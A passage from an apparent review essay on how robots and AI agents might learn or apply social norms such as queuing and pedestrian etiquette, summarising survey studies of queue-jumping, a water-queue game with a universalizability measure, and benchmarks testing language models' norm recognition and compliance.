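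Participants also rated how the jump would affect the first, middle and last person in the queue, the queue as a whole and the person jumping it. They then judged how often such a case would arise and how well things would go if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. The last judgment is a proxy for whether people could agree to a general exception.

| Place | Reason for jumping the queue | Wants what the queue is for? | Acceptable |
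|---|---|---|---|
| Deli | Diabetic who urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Deli | Replacing a dropped spoon | No | 85% |
| Deli | Refill of tap water | No | 56% |
| Deli | Very hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | Yes | 31% |
| Deli | Questions about a catering order for next week | No | 31% |
| Deli | Ordering a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Bathroom | About to vomit | Yes | 86% |
| Bathroom | Washing hands | No | 46% |
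| Airport | Flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| Airport | Works at a café inside the airport | No | 45% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in three hours | Yes | 19% |

The percentages come from a table in Awad and colleagues' 2022 preprint of the same study. The table evidently codes "not acceptable" as 1. It covers 400 people, so it probably includes some people excluded by the attention check.

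A flat ban fits these answers badly, since most people allowed the jump in 15 of the 25 stories. Awad and colleagues also consider a refined rule, under which people may jump the queue only if they do not want its main service. That rule handles the spoon and the sandwich, but it turns away the diabetic and lets the catering customer through. The preprint's table makes it possible to count how many individual answers each rule would match:

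| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Never jump the queue | 42% |
| Jump only if you don't want the main service | 56% |
| A separate verdict for each of the 25 reasons, set by the majority | 72% |
| The study's best models | 79% |

The last row comes from the journal version, which had 301 participants, so the comparison is rough. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, tied at 78.7 per cent with the researchers' own model, the SEP-net (for scenario, evaluation and preference). For each rating a participant gave, the SEP-net looks up the verdict that most people with similar ratings gave on the same story. It then predicts the verdict that most of these lookups return, using the place to break ties.

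The models therefore scored about seven points higher than a plain list of verdicts, but they needed each participant's own ratings of the consequences, which a robot beside a queue does not have. The list needs no ratings, but it gives no verdict on any reason beyond the 25 it covers.

Disagreement among participants also limits how well any rule can match their answers. At the airport, even a rule with a separate verdict for every reason matches only 60 per cent of the answers, because participants split almost evenly on most of the stories. A robot will annoy about two people in five if it lets through the passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes, and about three in five if it refuses.

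The rating about everyone jumping the queue tracked the verdicts most closely. Ratings of the benefit to the queue-jumper seemed to make no difference, and Awad and colleagues infer that participants considered only the burden on others. That inference is too strong, because their test compared people who had read the same story and so could not detect the effect of differences in need between stories. The diabetic and the fasting patient both want to buy food at the same counter, yet 89 per cent would let the diabetic go ahead and only 31 per cent would let the fasting patient do so.

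### What if everyone did it?

The study did not fit separate models based on rules, outcomes and agreement. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Tan and colleagues, 2023) came closer to doing so, using a simple video game. Eight characters queue for water, and one leaves the queue and heads straight for a well or a pond. Forty-nine people watched this on 39 maps and rated each case from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable).

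The maps separate what happened from what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Let $C_i$ be the number of steps character *i* needs to fetch water and store it, *L* the world in which everyone queues, and *w* the world under evaluation. The change in total welfare is

$$\Delta W(w)=\frac{\sum_i C_i(L)-\sum_i C_i(w)}{C_{\text{last}}(L)}$$

where $C_{\text{last}}(L)$ is the time the last character needs when everyone queues. Suppose queuing takes 240 steps in total and 40 for the last character. If one character sneaks ahead and the total falls to 230, the change is 10/40 = 0.25, a small gain. If all eight rush for the same narrow path and the total rises to 320, the change is −80/40 = −2. Kwon and colleagues call this second number the action's universalizability, and estimate it by simulating the rush five times on each map. On one real map, sneaking ahead raised total welfare, but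 participants still judged it wrong, as universalizability predicts.

A model with five predictors fitted the average judgements well. Removing each predictor in turn shows how much it contributed:

| Predictors in the model | Correlation with judgements |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.89 |
| Without universalizability | 0.84 |
| Without total welfare | 0.85 |
| Without places lost in the queue | 0.83 |
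| Without time lost by others | 0.88 |
| Without inequality in finishing times | 0.87 |

Outcomes alone explain 70 per cent of the variation, and adding universalizability (the question "what if everyone did it?") raises this to 79 per cent. A flat ban explains none of it, because it gives all 39 maps the same verdict, and no participant condemned every case. Universalizability helped to predict the judgements of 64 per cent of participants, and total welfare those of 51 per cent. With five predictors and only 39 averages, the fit would probably be somewhat worse on new maps.

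These experiments suggest "do not cut the line" as a useful default for designers, with exceptions that depend on the delay, the need and what would happen if others did the same. Like the survey answers on adoption and divorce, they show only what people think is right, whereas a social norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on what people believe others expect. Someone may see no harm in skipping the line for another soda and still wait because the others in line would disapprove. Also, all but one of the people in the water game had grown up in the United States.

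### Robots on pavements and in stations

Robots that move among pedestrians already encode several unwritten norms. According to *SoGuDiff* (2026), personal space is the most widely modelled. Surveys also list passing on a consistent side, resolving head-on encounters, respecting groups and moving in ways that others can interpret. Programmers usually turn each norm into a penalty and have the robot choose the path with the lowest total penalty. They set the penalty weights by hand or infer them from human demonstrations, using the kind of inverse reinforcement learning that recovered drivers' values.

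A penalty for getting too close works better than a fixed minimum distance. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide meets a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide on a pavement two metres wide. The largest possible gap is 0.9 metres. A robot that must keep 1.2 metres away cannot pass, and on a busy street it may wait indefinitely. If each metre short of that distance instead counts as 20 seconds of delay, passing counts as 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds, so the robot goes ahead whenever waiting would take longer.

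But the right weight depends on the place. A weight that suits a quiet park will make a robot timid in a rush-hour station, and tuning it for the station will make the robot rude in the park. Fixed priorities have a similar problem. If people always go first, a robot that needs five clear seconds to get through a doorway will never get in when someone arrives every three seconds. Distance also doesn't capture everything that matters to people. A robot that passes between a tourist and the friend photographing her from four metres away can stay more than 1.2 metres from both and still spoil the picture.

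*SoGuDiff* uses penalties only to generate example paths in many styles, which vary along four adjustable scales based on these conventions. It then trains the robot on these paths, so an operator can adjust the robot's style instead of committing to one set of weights. Someone still has to know which style suits the station.

Much less evidence comes from real public places. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of people meeting robots in transit spaces, notes that researchers have done most of this work in simulations and laboratories. It argues that even minimal compliance requires a robot to stop before hitting anyone and to recognise who is standing or walking together. A simulation can only test whether a robot respects the groups and distances that the simulation's programmers put in.

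*SocialNav-SUB* (2025) uses recordings of robots among pedestrians to test vision-language models. The models see the robot's camera view and an overhead map, with each pedestrian numbered, and answer questions about where people are, how they are moving and how they are interacting. Their answers are compared with those of several people who answered the same questions. This tests whether a model understands a scene, which is necessary for good manners but does not guarantee them.

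*ACME* (2026) assembles navigation data from several cultures and types of robot, because the norms people follow in shared spaces depend on culture and context. Such data could show that a robot should keep different distances from people in different countries. They would be less help in an international airport, where passengers used to different distances stand in the same queue.

### Learning norms from behaviour

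An agent could instead learn norms from what people do, including those nobody has written down. *EvoPlan* (2026) extracts norms from old logs of robots at work, without labels marking violations. A robot told to drive to the cafeteria should also stop at red lights and keep its distance from people, although the instruction mentions neither. The program condenses the logs into one formal constraint on movement, which a planner must then satisfy.

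Behaviour alone does not identify a norm. As Bicchieri points out, nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, and they would do so whatever others did or expected. If every robot in the logs passes to the left of a fountain, the reason could be a norm, a habit or a broken paving stone. Reactions to a violation would help to distinguish these explanations.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents can learn from such reactions. A newcomer joins a simulated café, shop or other place where an unstated norm applies to all six to ten agents, including the newcomer. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from training. Twelve govern where agents may go, eleven how or when they may move, eleven how they share seats and doors, and sixteen how they queue, for example in a zigzag or an L-shape. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross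 marks it, visible to everyone.

The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and revise its theory of the norm. It must then complete two errands in new situations without breaking the norm. The researchers built every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores norms and takes that route always fails. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best passed 55.3 per cent of the tests.

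The models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations but learned little from watching others obey norms or be punished for breaking them. Further training hardly improved this. This is a serious weakness for a robot in a public place, because a robot that learns mainly from its own mistakes will offend people before it learns the norms.

Real reactions are also much harder to read than a red cross. *Reading the Room* (2026) notes that people usually punish violations through silence, avoidance or exclusion, which rarely reveal which norm someone has broken. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), the most common response to a violation in most social settings is to do nothing, and language models wrongly expect observers to act. A robot that treats the absence of complaints as approval could keep pushing past people for months.

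### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about manners, so a designer could ask one what a situation requires. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes this as a way around the rigidity of earlier symbolic methods. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) had already tested the idea on queues by giving language models queue-jumping stories from the same line of research as Awad and colleagues' study.

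For models, knowing a norm is easier than acting on it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven tasks such as crossing a road, waiting in a queue, giving way and giving priority to an elderly person. The model receives an ordinary goal and a view of the scene from a robot's position, then plans a series of actions. It can always reach the goal with or without breaking the relevant norm, which the instructions do not mention.

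Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the plans reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of cases but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Compliance rose when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and rose further when they stated the specific rule. The models could often follow the norm, but without these instructions they failed to detect that it applied.

A further test with Gemini 3 Pro supports this reading. Zhao and colleagues gave the model the five most relevant entries from a collection of 150,000 written norms. These helped less than a plain description of the relevant parts of the scene, such as who was standing where, that mentioned no norms. Adding more written norms would therefore do little for a robot that overlooks the queue.

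Other tests show related weaknesses. In *EgoNormia* (2025), which uses first-person videos, models did worse than people mainly because they misjudged what was sensible or which norm took priority. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the object a speaker means when the answer depends on a norm of cleaning, tidying or serving. Even the strongest models struggled when norms were implicit, underspecified or in conflict, as most norms in public places are. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so current scores may well be higher.

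Culture is a separate problem, because a model can confidently describe the norms of the wrong country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates of how appropriate everyday behaviours are with survey answers from many societies. The study began with GPT-5 and repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models underestimated how much these norms vary between societies, so a robot that relied on such a model might apply much the same manners everywhere.

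### Letting a model read the scene and rules decide

Learned norms and language models cover situations that no rule-writer listed, but an inspector cannot read a trained network as she can read an explicit norm. A benchmark score of 55 per cent also does not guarantee that an agent will behave properly in the next queue it joins.

A hybrid keeps the explicit rules and uses a model only to supply the facts they depend on, such as "these six people are queuing" or "this man is about to be sick". The robot records the facts and the rules it applied, so an inspector investigating a complaint can tell whether the robot misread the scene or followed a bad rule. *EvoPlan* has a related structure: a language model translates the task into a formal planning problem, and the constraint learned from the logs limits which plans are allowed.

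Misread facts still lead to wrong verdicts, as with the pram labelled as a vehicle. If a rule depends on four facts and the model gets each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all four right in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent of cases. *NormAct* finds that models are bad at noticing what matters in a scene, which is the task this design gives them. The design is more likely to work where a few visible facts settle the matter, as in a roped-off queue, than where the norm depends on what people are thinking.

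Another way to divide the work is to use explicit rules to prevent serious harm and leave manners to the model. In terms of Sileno and Zurek's formula, the rules define the acceptable region and the model scores each action inside it. Rules might forbid touching anyone or exceeding walking pace near people, while the model decides on which side to pass and whether to wait while someone takes a photograph. If the model misjudges the local custom, the robot will be rude, but it will still move slowly near people and avoid touching them. The designer can verify the rules that prevent harm but has to test the robot's manners in the place where it will work.

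Kwon and colleagues' simulation suggests a way to handle exceptions that an inspector could check step by step. Their program used an ordinary route planner to work out what would happen if everyone left the queue, and its answers correlated at 0.84 with people's own estimates. A robot steward could run the same calculation before letting someone through. But the calculation requires information about what everyone wants and how long it will take, which is hard to get at a deli, though easy in a game about water.

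When people disagree as much as they did about the airport stories, even a perfect prediction of the majority view would leave many of them dissatisfied. For the passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes, the steward could skip the prediction and ask the people ahead of her whether they mind.
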